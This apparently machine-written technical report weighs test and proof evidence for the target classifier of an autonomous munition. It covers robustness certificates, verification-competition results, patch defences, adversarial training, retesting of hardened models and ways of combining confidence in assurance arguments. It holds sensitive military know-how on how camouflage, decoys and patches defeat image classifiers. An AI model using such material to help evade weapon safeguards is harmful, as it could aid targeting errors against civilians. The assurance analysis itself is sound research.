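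The ceiling on the failure rate also depends on the operational profile. Suppose that analysts can certify 70% of ordinary scenes but only 10% of scenes with snow at dusk. If snow at dusk makes up 5% of the profile, they can certify 67% overall and claim a 33% ceiling, before allowing for sampling error. Against an enemy who moves only in snow at dusk, the ceiling rises to 90% because the mix of scenes has changed, although each certificate remains valid.

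The munition could avoid relying on a sample by computing a certificate for each image it receives in flight. Suppose the certificate shows that no change within $\varepsilon$ would alter the answer for that image. If an attacker changed the original image by no more than $\varepsilon$, the original would have received the same answer, so the attack had no effect on it. The answer could still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the attack. The calculation would also have to be fast, whereas the competition model's verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per picture.

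### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The CIFAR-10 model belongs to a group of six that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art for certification. Their developer trained them to be easier to certify, which usually costs some ordinary accuracy. All are seven-layer image networks, and α,β-CROWN tried to certify 10,000 pictures for each:

| Dataset and limit per value | Network | Correct with no attack | Correct and certified | Out of time |
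|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

TinyImageNet's scores are low partly because it has 200 classes. In the first two rows, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but it might be more robust. If every image on which the verifier timed out were safe, the wide network would score 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%. A certified score depends on the verifier as well as the model, so a better verifier could raise it without any change to the weapon.

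Verifiers are improving quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 problems from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In 2026 it settled 160 on the same benchmark. Across the 2026 main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage isn't a certified accuracy, because the organisers of some benchmarks removed easy problems and others planted counterexamples.

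A network with high accuracy on ordinary inputs may still earn no robustness certificates. The competition included three traffic-sign networks whose internal values are mostly limited to +1 and −1 to save computing power. The most accurate of them classifies 96.45% of German signs correctly. Competitors didn't prove robustness in any of the 45 problems, which limited changes to between 1 and 15 brightness steps. The winning tool found counterexamples in 36 of them.

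Results for object detectors, which have to find an object as well as name it, are more encouraging but narrower. The tool proved 66 of 72 problems for a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. Each proof showed that at least one box would still identify the right object under any permitted change to the pixels. In those cases an attacker couldn't hide the object with such changes, but might still make the detector draw a second box around a tank that isn't there.

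### Certificates against patches

A patch attack can change pixels as much as it likes, but only inside a limited area. This is closer to a printed panel on a vehicle than a faint change to the whole image is. One family of defences uses masks that blank out part of the picture:

1. Analysts choose a set of masks such that any patch of the permitted size, wherever the attacker puts it, will lie entirely under at least one of them.
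2. They check that the classifier gets the clean image right under every mask.
3. In use, the system compares its answer for the unmasked image with its answers under the masks, and raises an alarm if any differ.

Suppose a patch causes a wrong answer. One of the masks covers the patch completely, so the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, which the classifier labels correctly. That label differs from the wrong answer, so the alarm goes off. Every harmful patch of the permitted size therefore triggers an alarm, including designs nobody has thought of.

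This guarantee, called certified detection, covers only images that pass the check in step 2. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends it to some images that the classifier gets wrong or labels differently under different masks. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification after deployment, when the image may already contain a patch. For object detectors, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists ObjectSeeker, a 2023 method that uses masks to certify against patches meant to hide objects.

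There seems to be no recent standard score for detectors under patch attack, comparable to the competition's figures for small pixel changes. A munition programme would have to measure its own score, which might be low because the munition's attacker bound allows covers on up to half of a vehicle's visible surface. Some masks would then have to hide at least half the vehicle, and the classifier would have to recognise it from the rest. An alarm also doesn't identify the vehicle. If the munition holds fire after every alarm, an enemy can protect a tank with any patch that triggers one.

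### Paint, decoys, viewpoint and several sensors

Suppose a tank fills 5,000 pixels of the munition's image and a printed cover changes half of them, moving each colour value by half its full range. The Euclidean size of that change is

$$\sqrt{2{,}500\times3\times0.5^2}\approx43,$$

about 37 times the smoothing radius of 1.16. Under the maximum norm, the cover changes values by about 127 steps, whereas the limits for the six CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet models range from 1 to 8. A certificate for small pixel changes is no evidence about this cover, for or against.

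Robustness certificates apply even less well to decoys. A certificate covers small changes to a given scene, but adding a plywood tank to an empty field is a large change. The classifier also has to correctly classify an object built to look like something else.

Viewpoint is easier to express mathematically, because a camera's position and angle take only a few numbers. The competition's benchmark for camera movement used indoor scenes and allowed the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. Within these limits, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to real views, because the benchmark lets each pixel vary separately within its range. A munition flying at 30 metres a second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in a third of a microsecond, so the proofs cover far less movement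 than a weapon needs.

When a system has several sensors, what a certificate proves depends on how the system combines them. Suppose a munition attacks only if its camera and its infrared sensor both indicate a military vehicle. For a civilian truck, a certificate for either sensor is enough to guarantee that the munition won't attack. For a tank, the enemy needs to fool only one sensor, so analysts need certificates for both. If they can certify the camera in 70% of scenes and the infrared sensor in 80%, but don't know how those scenes overlap, they can guarantee the right decision for at least 80% of trucks but only 50% of tanks. Both certificates must also apply to the same physical deception, such as a covering that changes a vehicle's colour and heat at once.

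Zhao argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight, and that turning evidence about a model into a claim about a system is still an open research problem. For the munition, a certificate for the classifier doesn't show that the detector will find the vehicle or that the tracker will follow the same one from frame to frame. The rest of the system can also correct the classifier's errors, for example if an operator rejects a wrong target.

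### What a certificate can support in accreditation

A programme could use the certificates and the random sample to support a claim such as "With 95% statistical confidence, an attacker limited to changes in set $S$ can make version 3 of the classifier fail in at most 40% of scenes drawn from this operational profile." The programme also has to show that everything the real attacker can do to a vehicle produces an image inside $S$. If $S$ contains only faint pixel changes, that argument fails for an attacker who paints the vehicle, and the programme needs other evidence for its ceiling on the failure rate.

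In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense says it expects formal methods, its term for mathematically rigorous analysis, to give more confidence than testing can where they apply. It also warns that testers will need expertise and access to automated tools. Its example of the scale possible is a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. That example is now dated. In a 2026 benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties let the attacker change only a single pixel. Expertise may also be less of an obstacle now. A small team using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, took two months to build Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026.

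The guidebook also notes that most formal methods assume exact real numbers, whereas many models use low-precision arithmetic. A munition's small processor may round more coarsely than the computer analysts used to verify the model. Analysts should therefore certify the version that will run on the munition and include its rounding in the proof.

Verifiers can also have bugs, so a reported proof may be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. In 2025, one tool listed 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29. Those totals add up to 219, so the tools must have disagreed on at least 19 problems. An accrediting official could ask for agreement between two independent verifiers, or for a proof that a simpler program can check. The competition's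 organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

The international standard on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, treats formal methods in Part 2 and statistical methods in Part 3. A December 2025 draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2025) describes statistical methods as complementary to formal ones because they can explore a wider range of conditions. The draft calls methods that estimate the probability of a violation "not sound", meaning they can't guarantee that there is no violation, though they can find counterexamples.

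For adversarial robustness, the draft suggests measuring how often a model errs under attacks of a fixed maximum size. With standard attack methods, this gives only a lower limit on $p_A$, so a programme that followed Part 3 alone would have no upper limit. The draft requires teams to choose their own pass marks and justify them before testing. It also defines adversarial examples as slight changes to an input, which excludes tyres placed on a bomber's wings.

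Formal proof may not be feasible for some models. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe a French research programme's method for safety-critical systems, which allows both proofs and tests with disturbed data. They concentrate on the tests because a model may be too complex to verify or may lack a precise specification. For example, "recognise a tank" is hard to specify in terms of pixels.

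Certificates are strongest for small networks whose inputs are a few physical quantities. One competition benchmark uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft. Three tools settled all 186 problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Each proof covers a whole region of possible encounters, so it doesn't need a random sample of scenes or an estimate of how common they are. Analysts could probably do the same for a small network that decides when the munition should abandon a dive, if its inputs were height, speed and angle.

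## What happens to natural reliability when a model is hardened?

Hardening usually makes a classifier fail more often when nobody is attacking it. If attackers can defeat the munition's classifier too easily, the obvious remedy is to retrain it on attacked images. The retrained classifier should resist attack better, but the 299 clean trials tested the old one, so they don't establish how reliable the new one is when it isn't under attack.

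### Training on attacks

The most common way to harden an image classifier is adversarial training, which nests a search for damaging inputs inside the ordinary training step:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $S$ for the set of permitted changes, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a typical recipe for CIFAR-10 pictures:

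1. Add a small random change to a training picture.
2. Work out which way to move each colour value to raise the loss, and move it by 2/255. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
3. Repeat the second step until there have been ten such moves.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the network does better on the damaged picture.

Each adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The search for worst-case inputs is only approximate, so the training gives no guarantee, and training with a weak search can be useless. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) trained one network with a one-step search and another with a ten-step search. Under a 20-step attack, the first classified 0.01% of pictures correctly and the second 45.80%.

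For the munition, $S$ would have to include printed covers and added panels. The search would design patterns, render them on a vehicle from many angles, and keep whichever fooled the classifier most. Nearly all published scores are for faint pixel changes, so they are only a rough guide to how much natural accuracy the classifier would lose through this hardening.

### Splitting the error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the failure rate under attack into two parts. In the notation used for the munition,

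$$p_A = p_N + p_B,$$

where $p_B$ is the share of scenes that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to flip the answer. The decision boundary is where the classifier switches from one answer to another.

Suppose the munition's classifier fails in 0.1% of natural scenes and 40% of attacked ones, so $p_B$ is 39.9%. Hardening might cut $p_B$ to 24.5% but raise $p_N$ to 0.5%. The failure rate under attack would then fall from 40% to 25%, but the classifier would make five times as many errors in natural scenes.

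The 2019 paper's training method, TRADES, works on both parts at once, using a loss with two terms. One rewards right answers on clean pictures, and the other penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked versions of the same picture, which pushes the boundary away from the data. Developers choose how heavily to weight the second term. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) varied a similar setting in another method and found that increasing it lowered natural accuracy and raised robust accuracy in both networks tested.

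### Does accuracy have to fall?

In some invented problems, hardening a model does make it less reliable on natural inputs. The 2019 paper divides a line into narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error rate of 0%, but an attacker who can shift each input by one stripe's width can raise its error rate to 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong 50% of the time, with or without an attack.

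*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a less artificial example. Each input has one strong clue, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and many faint clues, which are almost worthless individually but whose average is right more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 faint clues, an attacker can reverse them all by shifting each by 0.06, which is too little to reverse the strong clue, whose size is 1.

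To reach 99% natural accuracy, a classifier has to rely on the faint clues in at least four-fifths of the cases where the strong clue is wrong. An attacker can make an ordinary input look like one of those cases by reversing its faint clues. The classifier then usually follows the reversed clues and gets the answer wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without an attack. More data can't remove this trade-off between natural accuracy and accuracy under attack, because it comes from the classification problem itself.

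Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets aren't like this. In CIFAR-10's training set, even the most similar pictures from different classes differed in at least one colour value by 0.212 or more on a scale of 0 to 1, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. They also proved that if classes lie at least $2r$ apart, choosing the nearest class gives the right answer under every change smaller than $r$, so an accurate and robust classifier exists for such data. They blamed training methods for failing to find it, and showed that dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, recovered some of the loss.

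A related reply is that the networks are too small. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) constructs problems that simple classifiers can solve accurately, but that only much more complex ones can solve both accurately and robustly. Scale has helped in practice, but it requires a great deal of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by training on 300 million synthetic pictures. They predicted a plateau near 90%, and estimated that reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. People also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures, because roughly a tenth of the attacks changed a picture so much that its original label no longer applied.

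*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models and found that ten times as much data cut attack success by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large cut it by 13.4%. But the attacks were changes such as random noise, masks and altered styles, not searches for the worst input. More data can also increase the natural accuracy lost to hardening. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved natural accuracy when training pictures were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. A weapon programme with little footage might lose less natural accuracy than the benchmarks suggest.

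Yang and colleagues have the better argument for faint pixel changes, since nothing in those datasets forces a hardened model to lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. Their argument may not apply to the munition. If covers and panels can make a tank look exactly like a civilian truck, the two classes overlap and no classifier can label both correctly.

### Scores in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. These are the most robust models on three datasets, with the average cost of hardening across all the models tested on each:

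| Dataset and limit per value | Correct with no attack | Correct under attack | Average natural accuracy lost to hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model with an unhardened network of the same or similar design. The attack scores come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so a better attack could lower them. The newest model in the survey is from 2024.

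Measuring the loss of accuracy in percentage points understates the problem for a natural-conditions claim. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 0.5% of pictures wrong and the most robust one gets 6.4% wrong, about 13 times as many. The munition's buyer allows an error rate of 1%. Telling military vehicles from everything else may be easier than these benchmarks, but losing even one point of accuracy would use up that whole allowance.

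Larger hardened networks score higher both with and without an attack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four hardened ImageNet models tested on the same 1,000 pictures. The smallest, ResNet-101, scores 71.0% without an attack and 42.2% with one. Swin-L, more than four times the size, scores 79.7% and 62.3%, though part of the gap may come from ResNet-101's shorter training.

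Their main experiment gives reason to worry about attacks outside the training limit. They used an image generator to make pictures on which two hardened models disagreed, then showed the pictures to 60 people. Seventeen other hardened models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A model that resists faint pixel changes can still classify vehicles differently from a person.

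Papers on newer training methods report smaller losses in natural accuracy, but usually in comparison with other hardened models. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a method that raised both natural and robust accuracy compared with standard adversarial training. This is progress, but it doesn't show that a model can be hardened without losing natural accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports better robustness with a modest drop in natural accuracy, which it describes as a common trade-off.

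### Training against likely changes

Adversarial training focuses on the worst permitted change to an input, which random noise would almost never produce. A possible compromise is to train for probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model's answer stays correct after a random change. Zhao proposed searching for the widest region of damaging changes around an image instead of the single most damaging change.

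Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's September 2026 method starts from random noise and takes 100 partly random steps towards pictures that are both close to the original and damaging. During training, it gives slightly less weight to the pictures with the highest loss. They compared it with older methods on two networks and two datasets. These are the results for the smaller network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Correct with no attack | Correct under worst-case attack | Robustness to large random noise |
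|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 16.36% |
| Standard adversarial | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 77.33% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% |

Compared with standard adversarial training, the new method gained 3.6 points against noise but lost 13.3 points against the worst-case attack. Natural accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, and on CIFAR-100 the same network lost about a point. The method still scored 79.81% without the weighting, so most of the gain against noise came from how it generates images.

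This is a poor trade-off for the bounded-attacker claim. It could help the natural-conditions claim where sensor noise is the main problem, because no attacker chooses that noise.

### Testing the hardened classifier

A hardened classifier needs its own test evidence because training can change every parameter and cause new errors in scenes the old version handled well. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense warns that separate training runs on the same data can produce different models. It also requires test plans to identify the testing, regression and validation needed as models are trained.

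If hardening raises the true natural failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance of completing 299 trials without a failure falls from about 74% to about 22%. The test would then reject the hardened classifier about 78% of the time, even though it still meets the 1% requirement. A test of about 1,700 trials that allows ten failures would raise the classifier's chance of passing to 76% while giving the buyer the same protection. Hardening can therefore increase the number of acceptance trials needed more than fivefold, even when the classifier remains good enough.

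Paired tests can save some of that work. Testers run both versions on the same scenes and label only those where the answers differ, since scenes where they agree can't change the difference in failure rates. Suppose the versions disagree in 60 of 10,000 independent scenes, and labelling shows the new version is wrong in 50 of them and the old one in 10. The failure rate has risen by about 0.40 percentage points, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.53.

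But the new version's limit is the old limit plus this increase. The 299 clean trials showed only that the old version was below 1%, so any increase puts the new limit above 1%. To keep the new limit at 1%, the old version would have needed about 640 clean trials, and the combined limit would hold with only 90% confidence. Pairing also assumes that neither version trained on the scenes, and that the recorded footage shows what the new version would have seen. The footage would not show this if the new version gave a different answer and the munition steered differently as a result.

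Testers could instead use the earlier results as a prior. If they count each old trial as half a new one, they need only 150 new trials without a failure to reach the required 299. This assumes that the two versions have similar failure rates, which can be a cautious assumption after a repair but is optimistic after hardening, which is known to raise them. A classifier that fails in 1% of scenes has a 22% chance of passing 150 trials, compared with 5% for 299.

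A regression set is a fixed collection of scenes that every new version must pass, such as those on which earlier versions failed. It takes little effort to run and is good at catching old faults that return. But the scenes aren't a random sample, so passing gives no definite information about $p_N$, and relying on them means assuming that new faults will resemble old ones. If developers see the scenes, they can train on them. A sensible programme would use regression sets and paired tests to choose a version, then give that version a full random test on fresh scenes.

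### The retraining loop

Suppose the hardened classifier fails its natural test, and the developers retrain it on more clean footage until its natural accuracy recovers. Retraining also moves the decision boundary, so the earlier attack results and robustness certificates apply only to the old version. Ordinary training left the network in the table above with 0% accuracy under attack, so further ordinary training could undo much of the hardening. If the new version then fails its attack test, the developers harden it again, and the claim about natural conditions needs new evidence.

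Manual 5000.101 allows training and its checks to repeat until the model reaches the required performance, with no limit on attempts. That makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten versions all fail in 1% of scenes and each gets 299 fresh trials, there is a 40% chance that at least one will get through without a failure. A programme could agree in advance to allow three attempts and require 408 trials without a failure in each, which would keep the overall chance of such a lucky pass below 5%.

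To end the loop, the programme should set both limits before training and let developers balance natural and attack performance on their own data. The developers then freeze one version, and testers run both the natural and attack tests on that version. If it fails either test, its replacement must take both. The manual also calls for support for reverting a fielded system to an earlier version, so an accepted classifier can stay in service while its replacement is tested.

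Combining two networks could make it easier to balance natural accuracy against robustness. MixedNUTS mixes the answers of a hardened classifier and an ordinary one. Bunzel reports that it has the smallest gap in natural accuracy to the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, at 4.27 points. Developers can adjust such a mixture without retraining either network, but each new mixture still needs both tests. If no version or mixture meets both limits, more training of the same kind probably won't help. The programme would have to improve the sensors, narrow the stated use or ask the buyer to accept a higher failure rate.

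## Do the two kinds of evidence strengthen each other?

Natural trials and attack evidence strengthen each other very little, because they support different claims. When two lines of evidence support the same claim, each can make up for weaknesses in the other, and an assessor can judge the claim more probable than either line would justify alone. But the 299 clean trials put almost no limit on the failure rate under attack.

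### Two legs under one claim

Engineers often install two different safety devices for the same job so that a single fault is unlikely to disable both. A multi-legged argument applies this idea to evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe British examples. The safety case for the protection system software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had two legs, one based on the quality of the design process and the other on direct examination of the finished product. A 1997 defence standard suggested pairing logical proof with statistical testing. Bloomfield and Littlewood began developing a formal theory of how much a second leg adds, because none seemed to exist.

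In their theory, each leg has evidence and assumptions. Let $\alpha$ be the doubt that remains if the assumptions are true, and $u$ the probability that they are false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is at most

$$\alpha(1-u)+u.$$

If a protection system passes 4,603 tests without a failure, a doubt of $\alpha = 0.01$ remains about whether it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If there is also a 1% chance ($u = 0.01$) that the tests didn't represent real use, the total doubt rises to about 0.02. More tests of the same kind can reduce $\alpha$, but they can't bring the total below $u$.

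A second leg helps if its assumptions could be true when those of the first are false. For two statistical legs of equal strength, the limit on doubt becomes $\alpha(1-r)+r$, where $r$ is the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. With $\alpha$ and $u$ both at 0.1, one leg gives 81% confidence. Adding the second raises confidence to 85.5% if $r$ is 0.05 and to 89.1% if $r$ is 0.01. If the two sets of assumptions are always false together, $r$ is 0.1 and the second leg adds nothing.

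Pairing statistical tests with a logical proof can give more confidence. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, the tests alone give 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%, but together they give 98.1% if their assumptions fail independently. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubted that the assumptions would fail independently. An assessor who learns that the tests misrepresented real use might reasonably suspect that the engineers also misunderstood what the system was supposed to do.

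### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright examined such a pair with a Bayesian network, which models uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another. In the testing leg, an oracle judges whether each test succeeded. In the verification leg, analysts prove that the software meets its written specification. The legs are connected because an error in the specification can also make the oracle wrong.

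In one case, successful tests alone left a doubt of 0.12, a successful proof alone also left 0.12, and the two together left 0.045. This is a large improvement, although simply multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.014. It also depends on favourable beliefs about the assumptions. The assessor in this case gives a 35% chance that the specification is wrong and a 50% chance that the oracle is wrong, but only a 10% chance that both are. If the errors were independent, the chance of both would be 17.5%. Changing only that belief in Littlewood and Wright's formula gives these results:

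| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after tests alone | Doubt after proof alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the published case) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 17.5% (independent errors) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.069 |
| 25% (errors tend to occur together) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.091 |

Littlewood and Wright describe the association between the two errors as positive, but the probabilities they used to calculate 0.045 make it negative. The bottom row is probably more realistic when people derive the oracle from the specification, and in that row the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

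Favorable evidence can even lower confidence. In their example of 17,921 clean tests, suspicion of the oracle cut confidence from 0.996 to 0.668. The assessor also believed that a faulty oracle usually came with a faulty specification, and that a faulty specification made bad software more likely, so the probability that both were wrong rose from 0.4% to 33%. A successful proof can have the same effect because, in the model, any software passes a check against a wrong specification. In another example, one cut confidence from 0.9997 to 0.77.

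Adding a successful leg to another successful leg can also lower confidence. In one case, the assessor's confidence started at 0.80 and rose to 0.966 after a successful proof alone, to 0.9996 after successful tests alone, but only to 0.967 after both. Littlewood and Wright found this case by numerical search, and they leave open whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs.

The munition's assessor could face a similar problem with a red team that never succeeds. Suppose the assessor is initially 90% sure that the team is competent and its attacks work about 20% of the time. The assessor also gives a 5% chance that the team is too weak to succeed at all, and a 5% chance that the classifier is immune to its attacks. Thirty failed attacks almost rule out the first possibility, but they leave the other two equally likely, at about 49% each. The team could help the assessor distinguish between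 these two by attacking another classifier known to be vulnerable.

### Claims that cover different circumstances

The theory of multi-legged arguments assumes that both legs support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a way to calculate confidence when that isn't so. The US Air Force and DARPA supported the work. The right calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims beneath it. For two subclaims with confidence $c_1$ and $c_2$, three of the possibilities are:

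- **Diversity.** Both subclaims support the same conclusion in different ways. If their doubts are independent, the doubts multiply, and confidence is $1-(1-c_1)(1-c_2)$.
- **Partition.** Each subclaim covers its own hazards, components or operating conditions. Confidence is the weighted sum $w_1c_1+w_2c_2$, where the weights are each part's share of the total concern and add up to 1.
- **Conjunction.** The conclusion requires both subclaims to be true. Confidence is at least $c_1+c_2-1$, however the two doubts are related. Mathematicians call this a Fréchet bound.

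The natural-conditions and bounded-attacker claims mainly cover different circumstances. Their one logical link is that $p_N$ can't exceed $p_A$, so a 40% ceiling on failures under attack also limits natural failures to 40%. This is almost no help to the munition's buyer, who needs a natural limit of 1%.

Suppose the assessor has 0.95 confidence in the natural-conditions claim and 0.70 in the bounded-attacker claim, and regards attack as 60% of the concern. The three calculations give very different answers:

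| Reading | Calculation | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | $1-0.05\times0.30$ | 0.985 |
| Partition | $0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.70$ | 0.80 |
| Conjunction | $0.95+0.70-1$ | At least 0.65 |

The diversity figure is wrong for the munition. The assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that an attacker can exceed the 40% ceiling, and good performance in rain and snow doesn't make that less likely. Multiplying the two doubts could produce a low combined figure because the munition did well in natural conditions, even if the evidence that it withstands attack is weak.

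The partition figure is more reasonable, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this calculation for arguments divided by operating conditions. It gives the probability that the relevant claim is true for a randomly chosen situation, where 60% of situations are attacks. That could help a programme decide where to spend its testing budget. But the munition will meet both bad weather and enemies, and the top claim is that it is acceptable for all of its stated use. The weighted figure is also easy to inflate, because cutting the weight on attack from 60% to 10% raises confidence from 0.80 to 0.925 without any new evidence.

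The accrediting official relies on both limits at once, so accreditation depends on both claims being true. Confidence that they are both true is at least 0.65 and at most 0.70, the confidence in the weaker claim. Combining the failure rates into one risk figure is a separate problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the conjunction bound for general use because it falls quickly as an argument grows. Ten subclaims with 0.95 confidence each give a bound of 0.50, though this drawback is minor with two claims. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that some arguments need every subclaim to hold. One of their examples is a plan to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week, which works only if people detect the problem, revise the safety case and remove the system in time. If confidence in the three steps is 48%, 81% and 56%, each given that the earlier ones succeed, confidence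 in the plan is their product, about 22%.

In a multi-legged argument, shared assumptions reduce the benefit of a second leg, because one mistake can undermine both. But when both claims must be true, an overlap between the doubts slightly raises the probability that they are, for the same confidence in each. If mislabelled vehicles would invalidate both the natural and the attack results, the 5% and 30% doubts partly concern the same event, and joint confidence rises from 0.65 towards 0.70. However, discovering the labelling error would remove the support for both claims at once.

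### The disjoint-and-complete condition

In Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, each step of an argument has a "sideclaim" that states what must be true for the step to be valid. When subclaims cover different circumstances, the sideclaim is that they are disjoint (they don't overlap) and complete (together they leave nothing out). For the munition, completeness is the coverage condition, and it fails if neither claim covers ordinary camouflage.

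The method multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim. If the assessor is 0.90 confident that the two claims cover everything that matters, the partition figure falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The conjunction bound falls from 0.65 to 0.585 if doubt about coverage is independent of the other doubts, or to 0.55 if the assessor doesn't know how they are related. More trials under either claim won't remove this doubt, because neither set of trials includes the missing situations.

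When both claims have to be true, overlap between them matters less than a gap. If both teams test camouflaged vehicles, both claims can still be true. But in a partition, overlap makes it unclear how to weight the two claims.

### Where a second leg would help

Multi-legged arguments are still useful within each branch of the munition's case. For example, robustness certificates and red-team attacks both bear on the bounded-attacker claim, and each can cover attacks that the other misses.

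Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give a formula for what new evidence adds. If $C$ is the claim, $E_1$ the evidence so far and $E_2$ the new evidence, then

$$\frac{\Pr(C\mid E_1,E_2)}{\Pr(C\mid E_1)}=\frac{\Pr(E_2\mid C,E_1)}{\Pr(E_2\mid E_1)}.$$

New evidence raises confidence in a claim most when it would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but expected if the claim is also true. After a long run of successful tests, another success is already likely, so a different kind of evidence usually adds more.

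Suppose the assessor has 0.70 confidence in the 40% ceiling, based on certificates and supporting analysis, and a new red team then succeeds in fewer than 40% of scenes. The assessor thinks this result had a 90% chance if the ceiling is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. Confidence in the ceiling rises to 0.875. If the team is so weak that the result had an 80% chance even if the ceiling is wrong, confidence rises only to 0.72.

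The strong red team would raise the bound on joint confidence from 0.65 to 0.825. Extra natural trials could raise confidence in the natural-conditions claim from 0.95 to 0.99, but that would raise the bound only to 0.69. Natural trials are usually easier to run and score, so a programme may be tempted to do more of them even when its evidence that the system withstands attack is weaker.

### Can anyone trust the numbers?

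In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 methods of calculating confidence. They found implausible results from nine, mostly by making small changes to the inventors' own examples.

Some methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument let strong evidence hide bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway applied one to an argument covering 21 hazards, and the safety claim scored 0.801. When they replaced the good evidence about one hazard with strongly negative evidence, the score fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the method. Merging 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, cut the score to 0.079. In another method, confidence in safety depended very little on whether analysts had found all the hazards. It fell only from 90% to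 86% when confidence in the completeness of the hazard list fell from 99.9% to 0.1%.

Graydon and Holloway also objected that nobody has trustworthy data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, so assessors must use their own judgement for the inputs. People can then trust precise-looking results more than they should. The only direct evaluations of the methods were an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on these techniques when deciding whether to field a critical system.

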